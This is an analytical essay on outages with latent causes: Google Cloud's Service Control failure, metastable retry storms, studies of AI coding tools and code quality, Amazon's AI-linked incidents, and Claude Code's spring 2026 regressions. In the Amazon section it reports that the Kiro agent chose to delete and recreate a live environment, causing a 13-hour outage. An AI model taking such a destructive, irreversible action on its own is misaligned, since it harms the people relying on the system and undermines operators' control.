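Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had identified the cause within ten. Google had shipped the new code with an emergency off switch, which engineers had applied everywhere within 40 minutes of the start of the outage. Smaller regions recovered first.

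Recovery took longer in some larger regions. In one, us-central-1, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. Google had not programmed them to use randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random and increasingly long time before trying again. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and full recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

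Google said in its report that if the new code had been behind a feature flag, engineers would have caught the fault in staging, before the general release. That is plausible, but they would have had to test the code with a policy that had blank fields. Otherwise the test would have passed, as the regional rollout did. A flag, which controls who gets the new code, would more certainly have limited the damage, because a bad policy could have crashed the code only where Google had turned it on.

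Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags, to spread data between regions more slowly and to check that its systems use backoff when retrying requests. It also planned to make Service Control "fail open", so that if one check breaks, requests go through without it. Failing open makes an outage less likely, but a broken check could go unnoticed for longer because customers would see no errors to report.

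### What an investigator would have blamed

| | Knight Capital | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the dormant defect | 2005: Knight moves the count that told Power Peg to stop | 29 May 2025: Google adds code without adequate error handling |
| Trigger | 1 August 2012: orders reach a server that still runs Power Peg | 12 June 2025: a policy with blank fields reaches Service Control |
| Lag | About seven years | 14 days |
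| Likely suspect on the day | The new trading code, or the technician who missed a server | The invalid policy |

Google's lag was short because its new code was meant to handle policies the company expected to use, so a policy that would run the code was likely to arrive soon. Knight had retired Power Peg, and the code did not run again until programmers happened to reuse an old setting. If they had reused that setting in 2006, the lag would have been about a year.

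The lag also depends on which loosening an investigator counts. Knight left unused code on its servers in 2003, nine years before the failure, and the unchecked installation that missed a server came only days before it. The 2005 change is the best starting point for explaining why Power Peg would not stop, because it removed the code's control, while the missed server explains why Power Peg started. These two are close to what Reason called a latent condition and an active failure, and the loss required both.

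An investigator who looked only at 1 August 2012 would probably have suspected the new code. Looking back slightly further would have revealed the server the technician had missed, and Knight could have disciplined the technician and required a second check. Those steps would have been a real improvement, but they would not have led Knight to look for other retired functions that no longer worked, or to retest old code after changing it.

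Google's first public explanation identified only the trigger. thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025) summarises a preliminary notice that attributed the outage to an invalid automated quota update. Google's statement, quoted in Hollywood Life's *Google Cloud Outages* (2025), added that engineers had bypassed "the offending quota check" to recover. Only the full report connected the outage to the code of 29 May. Google's engineers had switched off the new code within the first hour, so the short explanation had not misled them. But if they had believed it and only corrected the blank fields, the next policy with a blank field could have crashed Service Control again.

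### Outages that outlast their trigger

Correcting the data and switching off the faulty code did not restore us-central-1 quickly, because so many programs were trying to restart. Some outages are even harder to end because the system's response to overload keeps it overloaded after the original fault is gone. Bronson and colleagues, drawing on failures at Facebook, named these "metastable failures" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

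They distinguish the trigger from the state the system was in beforehand. In a stable state, the system recovers by itself from a temporary overload. In a vulnerable state, it works normally, but a large enough trigger can start a feedback loop that prevents recovery, even if no part of the system contains a bug. The outage continues until somebody breaks the loop.

Retries are the usual example. Suppose a server can handle 300 requests a second and customers send it 280. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives those two figures, and the rest of this example is invented. If a customer's software gets no answer within two seconds, it stops waiting and sends the request once more. A fault then cuts the server's capacity to 100 requests a second for ten seconds.

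| Stage | Requests arriving per second | Requests handled per second | Change in backlog per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 280 | 280 | 0 |
| Fault begins | 280 | 100 | +180 |
| Retries begin, about 3 seconds later | 560 | 100 | +460 |
| Fault ends | 560 | 300 | +260 |
| Engineers switch off retries | 280 | 300 | −20 |

When the fault ends, about 3,700 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 12 seconds. By the time the server reaches it, the customer's software has timed out and sent the request again. The server is working at full speed, but almost all of its responses arrive too late. Every customer therefore retries, and the backlog keeps growing even though nothing is wrong with the server any more. Without retries, the same fault would have left a backlog of 1,800 requests, which the server would have cleared in 90 seconds.

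An engineer who looks for the cause at this point will find a ten-second fault that is already over. The engineer has to switch off the retries or turn away at least half the customers until the queue shortens to end the outage.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derived a level of demand below which a system can't get stuck in this way:

C_stable = C_norm / (w_L × w_C)

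Here C_norm is normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example, one retry doubles the load and doesn't change capacity, so the threshold is 300/2, or 150 requests a second. Allowing two retries lowers it to 100. With no limit on retries, there is no safe level. The threshold is conservative, so a system running above it may still recover if the trigger is small or short.

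Companies run above the threshold because staying below it is expensive. In the example, they would have to leave half the server's capacity idle every day to guard against a rare event. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database if it adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that handles 90% of requests. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Requests then time out before their answers reach the cache, so the cache stays empty.

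A system can also become vulnerable without anyone intending it. If demand in the retry example rises from 140 to 280 requests a second over two years, it passes 150 at some point with no visible effect. The retry rule has not changed, but it is no longer safe, which is the same kind of loosening as in the Ariane 5 case. The lag lasts until the first trigger large enough to start the loop.

Huang and colleagues showed that a small difference in a fault can determine whether a system recovers. They ran a replicated database at about 6,200 requests a second, with up to four retries per request, and temporarily cut the processing power of its main server. The database recovered from a 78% cut lasting ten seconds. After an 80% cut of the same length, its useful output fell by about 90% and it did not recover during the rest of the 500-second run. It did recover when they shortened the 80% cut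 to nine seconds, or when they reduced the normal load by about 30%. If engineers at a real company had seen the nine-second fault and later the ten-second one, they might well have looked for a second cause.

### The record of such outages

In the same 2022 work, Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 metastable failures, and added one from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the previous decade were metastable failures. The longest outage in the survey, at IBM, lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations and undetected bugs, triggered about 45% of the public cases, and about 35% involved a surge in demand.

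These figures cover outages that companies thought serious enough to report publicly. The reports were often short, and Huang and colleagues marked several cases as only plausibly metastable. The survey shows that the pattern recurs at many companies, but not how many systems run in a vulnerable state for years without trouble.

Huang and colleagues also observed in the survey that many engineers begin by fixing the trigger, probably because they mistake it for the root cause. At Twitter, for example, engineers raised the load on an established service as a test. Requests queued up and filled the memory, so the program spent more time clearing out old data and less time answering requests, which lengthened the queue. The engineers then reduced the load to well below its level just before the peak, but requests kept failing until they restarted the service. Similar incidents happened many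 times, and engineers sped up other services, changed the memory settings or added servers, depending on which measurement looked unusual. Each of these changes made the system less vulnerable, but none removed the feedback loop.

A fix made after one outage can worsen the next. After an outage in 2013, engineers at the music service Spotify added detailed logging of failed requests to help them understand future outages. When demand surged again, each failed request took more work to handle because of the logging, which added to the overload. At AWS, a database called SimpleDB went down in June 2014 after its storage servers overloaded a service they depended on. Engineers decided that the servers had given up too early and should keep retrying. About a year later, another AWS database, DynamoDB, had a similar outage in which retries from storage servers sustained the overload. Huang and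 colleagues present this as an example of learning the wrong lesson, though they do not show that the decision about SimpleDB affected DynamoDB.

A Microsoft outage in July 2021 combined a feedback loop with a short lag. Engineers rushed out inefficient code on the Friday before a long holiday weekend. Traffic was low, which may be why the usual release checks missed the problem. When people returned to work, the system could not keep up, and retries helped sustain the outage. An investigator who looked only at that day would have seen an ordinary increase in traffic.

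The engineer Marc Brooker welcomed the 2021 work but thought it overstated its novelty. Brooker (2021) wrote that such problems are well known in control engineering, operations research and health care, and that the work's observations about organisations echo Rasmussen. The resemblance is close, since a vulnerable system is one with little safety margin left.

### Finding the vulnerable state before a failure

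Recent research has moved from explaining past outages towards predicting them. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Customers' software waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The simulation raised demand to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. With a queue limit of 150 requests, the server had still not recovered when the simulation ended 30 minutes later, whereas it recovered with a limit of 35.

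The longer queue is the dangerous setting, although it looks more generous. At 10 requests a second, the last request in a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, but the customer's software stops waiting after 5. In a queue of 35, the last request waits 3.5 seconds and gets an answer in time. Average load doesn't reveal this problem, since the server was running at half its capacity before the surge.

Stress-testing a real service under every combination of settings would take far too long, so Isaacs and colleagues first use a quick mathematical model to find the risky combinations. They check those by simulation, then stress-test only the few that remain. The approximations can affect the results, though. When they reproduced the failure on real cloud infrastructure, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and they had not yet found out why.

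Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, developed the mathematics behind that first step. In their main example, a server that can handle 10 requests a second normally receives 9.5. Demand rises to 20 for 200 seconds and then returns to normal, but 600 seconds later the queue is still full. It clears quickly if demand is reduced to 8 requests a second. In the standard queueing model without retries, even a full queue eventually empties as long as demand is below capacity.

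Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, criticize most earlier work for describing the symptoms, usually overload, instead of the underlying structure. They distinguish a metastable failure from a metastable fault, which is a cycle of components whose attempts to recover disrupt one another. For example, a customer's software retries when it gets no answer, and the server then wastes capacity answering duplicates. The fault can be present for years without causing a failure, depending on the order in which the system does its work. Power Peg also lay dormant for years, but an engineer who inspected each component of a metastable fault separately would find nothing wrong.

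This view suggests remedies other than turning customers away. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30, and found that lengthening the wait between retries eliminated the failure. They prefer to let the server answer new requests before retries, so that fewer customers need to retry. They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, a form of metastable failure that a search for overload could miss. So far they have applied the method to simplified models, and they call it a modest first step towards using it on production software.

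Aleksey Charapko, who worked on both the original 2021 account and the 2022 survey, argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that companies can run systems in the vulnerable state if engineers manage the risk. Charapko recommends that engineers understand their workloads, design systems that resist likely triggers and protect the most vulnerable components. For many companies this will be cheaper than leaving half their servers idle. But they have to reassess the risk as traffic grows, because a system that could absorb a ten-second fault last year may not survive the same fault today.

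## AI-assisted coding: open-source projects and Amazon's outages

A growing workload can also weaken a control that depends on people, even if no one changes the control. Since 2024, many programmers have worked with AI tools that write whole features, and a team that adopts one can produce much more code without hiring more reviewers. The team still reviews every change, but each reviewer has more to read, so the reviews may become less thorough.

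That last step is an inference, because none of the studies below measured how carefully people reviewed code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the nearest evidence, a finding by Xu and colleagues that AI-assisted code needs more rework to meet a project's standards and that experienced core developers do a disproportionate share of it. Those developers often review other people's code too, so the rework may leave them less time for reviewing.

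The effects of less thorough review could be hard to trace afterwards. In an invented example, a team makes 100 changes a week, one in ten contains a serious mistake, and reviewers miss a tenth of these mistakes. The team then adopts an AI tool that adds 50 changes a week with the same rate of mistakes, and the hurried reviewers start to miss a fifth of all serious mistakes.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
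|---|---|---|
| Changes written by hand | 100 | 100 |
| Changes written by AI | 0 | 50 |
| Changes with a serious mistake | 10 | 15 |
| Share of mistakes that reviewers miss | 10% | 20% |
| Failures a week | 1 | 3 |

Failures have tripled to three a week, but two of those three come from handwritten code. An investigator who checks each failure for AI-written code will find it in only one, and may decide that the tool is a minor problem. If the reviewers had kept up, there would have been 1.5 failures a week. A team could keep up by adding reviewers or automated tests, or by having AI do some of the reviews, and some teams presumably do.

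### What changed in projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can edit many files, run commands and test its own work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025, estimated Cursor's effect on open-source projects hosted on GitHub.

Developers rarely announce that they have adopted Cursor, but some add a file of instructions for it to their project. In their study, He and colleagues used the date the first such file was added as the adoption date. To leave out toy projects and spam, they kept only projects with at least ten GitHub stars. That left 806 projects, mostly small, with a median of three contributors.

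A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a team may adopt a new tool just when its project is growing quickly. He and colleagues therefore matched each project that adopted Cursor with up to three that had not, choosing projects with the same main programming language and a similar history of activity. This gave them 1,380 comparison projects.

They compared the two groups with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the code in adopting projects goes from 1,000 warnings to 1,500, while the code in similar projects goes from 1,000 to 1,150. Something other than the tool evidently pushes warnings up by 15%, so the tool's share is only the remaining gap:

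1.5 / 1.15 ≈ 1.30, or 30% more warnings than expected

He and colleagues used a more elaborate version. They modeled how projects normally develop, using data from months without Cursor, and then predicted how each adopter would have developed without the tool. The result is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel paths without Cursor. Nobody can check that directly, but the groups did not diverge significantly in the months before adoption.

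Projects sped up sharply but briefly. In the first month, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits (saved batches of changes). In the second month, commits were still up 14.5%. After that, neither measure was clearly above the expected level. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added were up 28.6% and commits showed no clear change.

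The changes in the code itself lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code automatically without running it, rose by 30.3%. Complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 41.6%. Both were still higher six months after adoption. The article's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which does not match its results table.

Both measures are totals for the whole project, so they usually rise as the amount of code grows. When He and colleagues adjusted for that growth in a second analysis, they found no clear effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects. Most of the extra warnings may therefore come from more code rather than worse code, though someone still has to deal with them.

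### Does complexity explain the lost speed?

A short burst of output followed by a slowdown looks like the capability trap in miniature. He and colleagues tested part of that idea by estimating how a project's complexity in one month affects the amount of code its developers add in the next. The coefficients in their table of results imply that

lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.718)

With complexity held constant, adopting Cursor multiplies the lines added by about 2.84. To cancel that gain, complexity would have to reach 2.84^(1/0.718), or about 4.3 times its earlier level. The measured rise was only 1.42 times, which reduces output by about 22%:

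1.42^(−0.718) ≈ 0.78

The same calculation for warnings gives a reduction of about 14%. The two reductions come from separate models and probably overlap, so adding them would be wrong.

He and colleagues write in their text that doubling complexity cuts the lines added by 64.5% and doubling warnings cuts them by 50.3%, but their coefficients imply smaller cuts of about 39% and 33%. Even the larger effects are too small to cancel the gain from Cursor. He and colleagues accept that complexity alone probably does not explain the lost speed. They suggest that many developers tried Cursor on tasks it did well, became frustrated when it struggled with harder ones, and stopped using it.

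Some evidence supports this explanation. Projects still added code faster than expected in months when developers were editing their Cursor instructions, a sign that they had not abandoned the tool. Warnings and complexity also rose more in those months. But developers may edit the instructions mainly when a project is busy anyway, and the study has no direct record of who was using Cursor or how much.

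The added complexity therefore probably does slow developers down later, but by less than the faded speed gain suggests. A manager who reviewed the tool after one month would see its benefit at the peak, when the extra complexity had barely begun to slow anyone down. At four months, the same manager might blame the complexity for a fall in output that came mostly from developers giving up on the tool.

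### Autonomous agents and written rules

Newer agents can complete a task alone and submit the change for approval, which is called a pull request. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu applied nearly the same method to these agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (January 2026). They included only projects with at least ten pull requests by agents, and counted each project as an adopter from the first one.

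The results depended on whether a project had used AI before. In 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, developers and agents together added 77% more lines of code than expected, and the gain lasted through the six months of follow-up. The 117 projects that already used an AI code editor had no clear average gain, and by the sixth month they were adding an estimated 61% or so fewer lines than expected. Overall, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%.

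These estimates are less secure than the Cursor results because some of the differences appeared before adoption. In a few of the months before it, warnings and complexity in the adopting projects already differed from what the comparison predicted. In the group with an earlier AI editor, complexity was significantly raised two months before the first pull request by an agent, so the agents are unlikely to have caused that increase. Agarwal and colleagues call these early differences concerning but see no sustained trend. The estimate for the group with an earlier AI editor deserves little weight, since it also rests on only 73 comparison projects.

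In August 2026 Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reanalysed these projects to see whether written rules were associated with a smaller rise in complexity. Some teams control AI agents through configuration files kept in the project, with instructions such as running certain checks before declaring a task finished. The researchers compared projects that had at least one AI configuration file with projects that had none, and included only those where agents had been the first AI tool.

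| Study | Group | Adopting projects | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Adopted Cursor | 806 | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents as the first AI tool | 401 | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents after an AI editor | 117 | −6% (unclear) | +19% (unclear) | +43% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Agents, no configuration files | 214 | +48% | +24% | +53% |
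| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Agents, with configuration files | 182 | +69% | +14% | +27% |

"Unclear" means the estimate could easily be zero. The last two groups come from the 401 projects in the second row, excluding a few that had disappeared.

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with written configuration as in those without it, but the gap could be due to chance. On the logarithmic scale of the analysis, the estimated increases are 0.236 with written configuration (standard error 0.077) and 0.423 without it (standard error 0.118). If the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.187 is about 1.3 times its own standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2. This check is rough because the two groups share comparison projects.

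The timing also complicates the comparison. Only 3.8% of the projects with configuration had any before the month they adopted an agent, so nearly all of them added rules in that month or later. If teams wrote rules because quality was already slipping, the comparison understates the benefit. But teams that write rules may also test more or use better models, which would make the benefit look larger than it is. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe the result as a source of hypotheses, which seems right. Rules take little effort to write, so a team could reasonably try them on this evidence, as long as it did not cut reviews in exchange.

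Teams seldom update these files. In a separate set of company projects, 74% of the files had never changed after teams added them. An unchanged rules file can become a weaker control as the project around it changes, although a short list of sound rules may need no revision.

None of these studies counted failures. A static-analysis warning may be a false alarm, and a complicated program can run for years without trouble. The complexity score was also designed for code that people write and read, so it may be a poorer guide to code that AI will maintain. These measures may be leading indicators, but researchers would have to follow the same projects for longer to find out whether bugs or outages follow. Results may also differ between open-source projects and companies, many of which require code reviews and have dedicated testers. The data end in 2025, before today's stronger models, which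 may write cleaner code but also much more of it.

### Amazon's Kiro incident

Amazon has published little about how its outages happened. The first disputed outage involved Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had launched in July 2025. Managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use of AI coding tools and were tracking adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

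In mid-December 2025, engineers let the AI agent Kiro change a system behind a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the tool was down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper had first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four unnamed people, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes. One of them called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon's AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve their changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

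Amazon replied that user error, not AI, caused the interruption, because access controls had been misconfigured. It said the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. In a reply quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to live systems.

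Both explanations can be true. The excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to carry it out. An engineer with the same access could have done so by hand, but Amazon's argument does not show that one would have. Peer review is a sensible remedy under either explanation, because a second person might have stopped the deletion whether an engineer or an agent proposed it.

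It is less clear that Amazon had loosened a control. Somebody may have given the engineer too much access months earlier, in which case the excess was a dormant defect. Or the engineer may have had that access for years without trouble, until an agent started using it. Amazon has not said when the permissions became too broad, so outsiders cannot work out how long the lag was.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier AWS incident, which employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. In February, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But in March the newspaper reported that Amazon had said the second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service". The two replies are consistent if the incident affected only an internal system. Both incidents were separate from the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted Snapchat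 and Fortnite. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, Engadget reported.

### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week, as Roytburg reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). NDTV, summarising internal documents that Business Insider obtained, describes two of them. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident, which Amazon Q helped cause, involved about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody changed the live system without following the formal documentation and approval process. The site and app were down for nearly six hours.

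Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting on 10 March. In a briefing note for the meeting, Amazon staff described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The trend went back to the third quarter of 2025. The note also cited new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw both versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been removed before the meeting.

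Accounts of the new approval rules differ. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The documents summarised by NDTV describe a broader 90-day policy, under which engineers would need two reviewers for a change to any of about 335 critical systems, and would have to use a documentation and approval tool as well as automatic checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

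Amazon disputed much of the coverage in a statement of its own:

- Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code.
- In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.
- The cause was unrelated to AI. Amazon's systems had allowed a user error to have a "broader impact than it should have".
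- The outages were separate and unrelated, and they affected the retail business, not AWS.
- Amazon had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.
- Reviewing outages was a routine part of the weekly meeting.

The company also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the company denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

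### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from wording. If an engineer follows an AI tool's advice but makes the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but includes no AI-written code. Amazon's count also covers outages its team reviewed from a period of about a week, whereas the deleted reference was to a pattern going back several months. One incident in that week doesn't rule out several more since the summer.

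The dispute over approvals is partly of the same kind. If Amazon required two reviewers for every change to a critical system, the rule would cover AI-assisted changes, yet Amazon could truthfully deny having introduced a rule about AI. But its denial directly contradicts the Financial Times' report about junior and mid-level engineers, and only the text of the policy could settle which is right.

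Amazon's claim that the wiki incident was unrelated to AI is harder to accept. A person reading the outdated page could have made the same mistake, as the company's argument implies, but might also have noticed the page's age or asked a colleague. The tool presented its advice as current enough to act on. The page was probably a dormant defect, since it was already wrong before the engineer acted on that advice. Correcting it would remove one trigger but leave other outdated pages for the tool to find. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, but gave no details.

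One AI-linked incident out of four is also weak evidence that AI made changes riskier. If engineers used AI for half of their changes and those changes were no riskier than the rest, about half of all incidents would still involve AI. To find out whether AI added risk, Amazon would have to compare the failure rates of changes made with and without it. Even that comparison could miss an effect on review, because overloaded reviewers may let through mistakes that people made by hand, as in the invented team above.

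The largest loss involved a different control, the formal approval of changes. The outage of 5 March, when a change bypassed that approval, accounted for 98% of the 6.42 million orders lost in the two incidents with published figures. An investigator would need to know whether engineers had been skipping approval more often since they began producing code faster, or had always skipped it occasionally. Without a record of earlier exceptions, the investigator couldn't tell whether the outage resulted from gradual loosening or from one careless decision.

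Job cuts are another possible cause. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because they had fewer staff, which Amazon disputes. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. These cuts came too late to start a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025, but they could have made it worse. Amazon had also cut more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, and the effects of those cuts could have taken years to appear. Kiro's launch in July 2025 fits the start of the trend better, but the timing is weak evidence because a company that size changes many other things in the same quarter.

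| Open question | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI-assisted changes cause more outages from mid-2025? | A reference in one version of a briefing note | A list of severe incidents, with failure rates for changes made with and without AI |
| Did reviews become less thorough? | Reports that engineers were producing more code | Changes per reviewer, time spent on each, and mistakes missed, before and after the tools spread |
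| Why could Kiro delete the environment? | Amazon's account of misconfigured access | AWS's internal report, the date of the access error and a log of what the engineer approved |
| Did Amazon add an approval rule for AI-assisted changes? | A press report and Amazon's denial | The policy before and after 10 March |
| Why did somebody edit the note? | Press reports of two versions | The editing history and the reason given for the change |

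The edit to the note could mean that managers hid an embarrassing finding, or that somebody checked the incidents and found the first draft wrong. The draft itself was not an investigation. But if it was right, removing the reference would have made staff at the meeting less likely to look for a cause older than the week's outages.

### Blaming AI too quickly

The first explanation of an outage can spread before anyone has tested it. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) is an AI incident database entry whose AI-generated summary attributes outages in both Amazon's store and AWS to AI-assisted changes and names inadequate review of AI-generated code as the cause. The Financial Times had treated the AWS incidents separately from the store outages, and Amazon denies that any of the March outages involved AI-written code. The entry carries a notice that it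 does not represent the OECD's official views, but a researcher who counts such entries could easily treat a disputed cause as an established one.

Outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies in November 2026 drew attention to AI, according to *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, and traced it partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer.

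## Claude Code in spring 2026: three overlapping changes that looked like one decline

In March and April 2026, many users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and warnings from security professionals about the code the agent was producing. The case involves lost quality rather than physical harm, but it is useful because its events are unusually well dated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, attributed the problems to three separate changes.

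The three changes altered Claude Code's harness, the software between a developer and a language model, but not the model itself. A harness supplies the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), runs commands for it and controls how much of the earlier conversation it receives.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or repaired | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April (22 April for some subscribers) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
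| Caching error that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### What each change did

Claude models reason in text before they act, and the effort setting influences how much. More reasoning usually gives better results but takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance sooner. Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February, and for some users the model then thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a dialog box. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Reasoning also gives a model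 a chance to notice a mistake before acting on it, so lowering the default loosened a control, though Anthropic made the change knowingly.

The caching error came from an attempt to make old sessions cheaper and quicker to resume. Each request to the model normally includes the whole conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches recently used text so that it costs less to process again, but the text drops out of the cache after a period of inactivity. On 26 March Anthropic started removing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, since the model would have to reprocess the conversation anyway. The program was supposed to do this once each time a user resumed an idle session, but because of a bug it did so on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning.

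Claude therefore went on working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The cache also stopped working for these sessions, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

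Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. The limit was 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran broader tests, and on one of them Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the limit. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A Reddit user cited in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* said that instructions to be brief remained afterwards. But the phrases this user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not part of the length limit, so they do not show that the withdrawal failed.

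Reversing the changes did not repair code that users had already accepted. Another Reddit user pointed out that people working with the agent directly can see a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed until several tasks later. Some mistakes from those weeks may still be undetected in users' projects, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many.

### Why nobody could see three causes

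By Anthropic's dates, the lower effort and the caching error overlapped for 12 days, and nothing was wrong between 10 and 16 April. Many individual subscribers had no such break. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the reversal of 7 April covered business plans, people using an API key and people using Claude through another company's cloud. Pro and Max subscribers stayed on medium effort with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until the week of 20 April, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* gives 22 April as the date of the release that changed this, two days after the date Anthropic gives for resolving all three issues. The announced reversal therefore made no difference to a Pro subscriber on Opus 4.6, for whom medium effort overlapped with both of the other changes.

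Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints together looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the first reports hard to tell apart from ordinary variation in feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in ten sits idle for more than an hour, and the caching error raises the share of those sessions that go badly from 10% to 20%. If the share for other sessions stays at 10%, the overall share rises only to 11%, which a manager could dismiss. But a user who often returns to old sessions would find the tool much worse.

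Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but the programmer Simon Willison reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that he had 11 open on his computer, after closing dozens a few days before. He estimated that he spent more time in idle sessions than in recently started ones.

Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the problems. Many of them used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, not the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the caching error harder to find. One, which applied only to staff, changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the error in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

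Customers had too many possible causes to choose from. Claude Code went from version 2.1.69 on 5 March to 2.1.116 on 20 April, and most releases contained many changes. Anthropic had also tightened usage limits at busy times and shortened how long it cached some text, as Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reported in mid-April. Some users cited falling benchmark scores as proof that the model had got worse. The researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the scores came from different sets of tests, and that results on the tests common to both sets had changed little.

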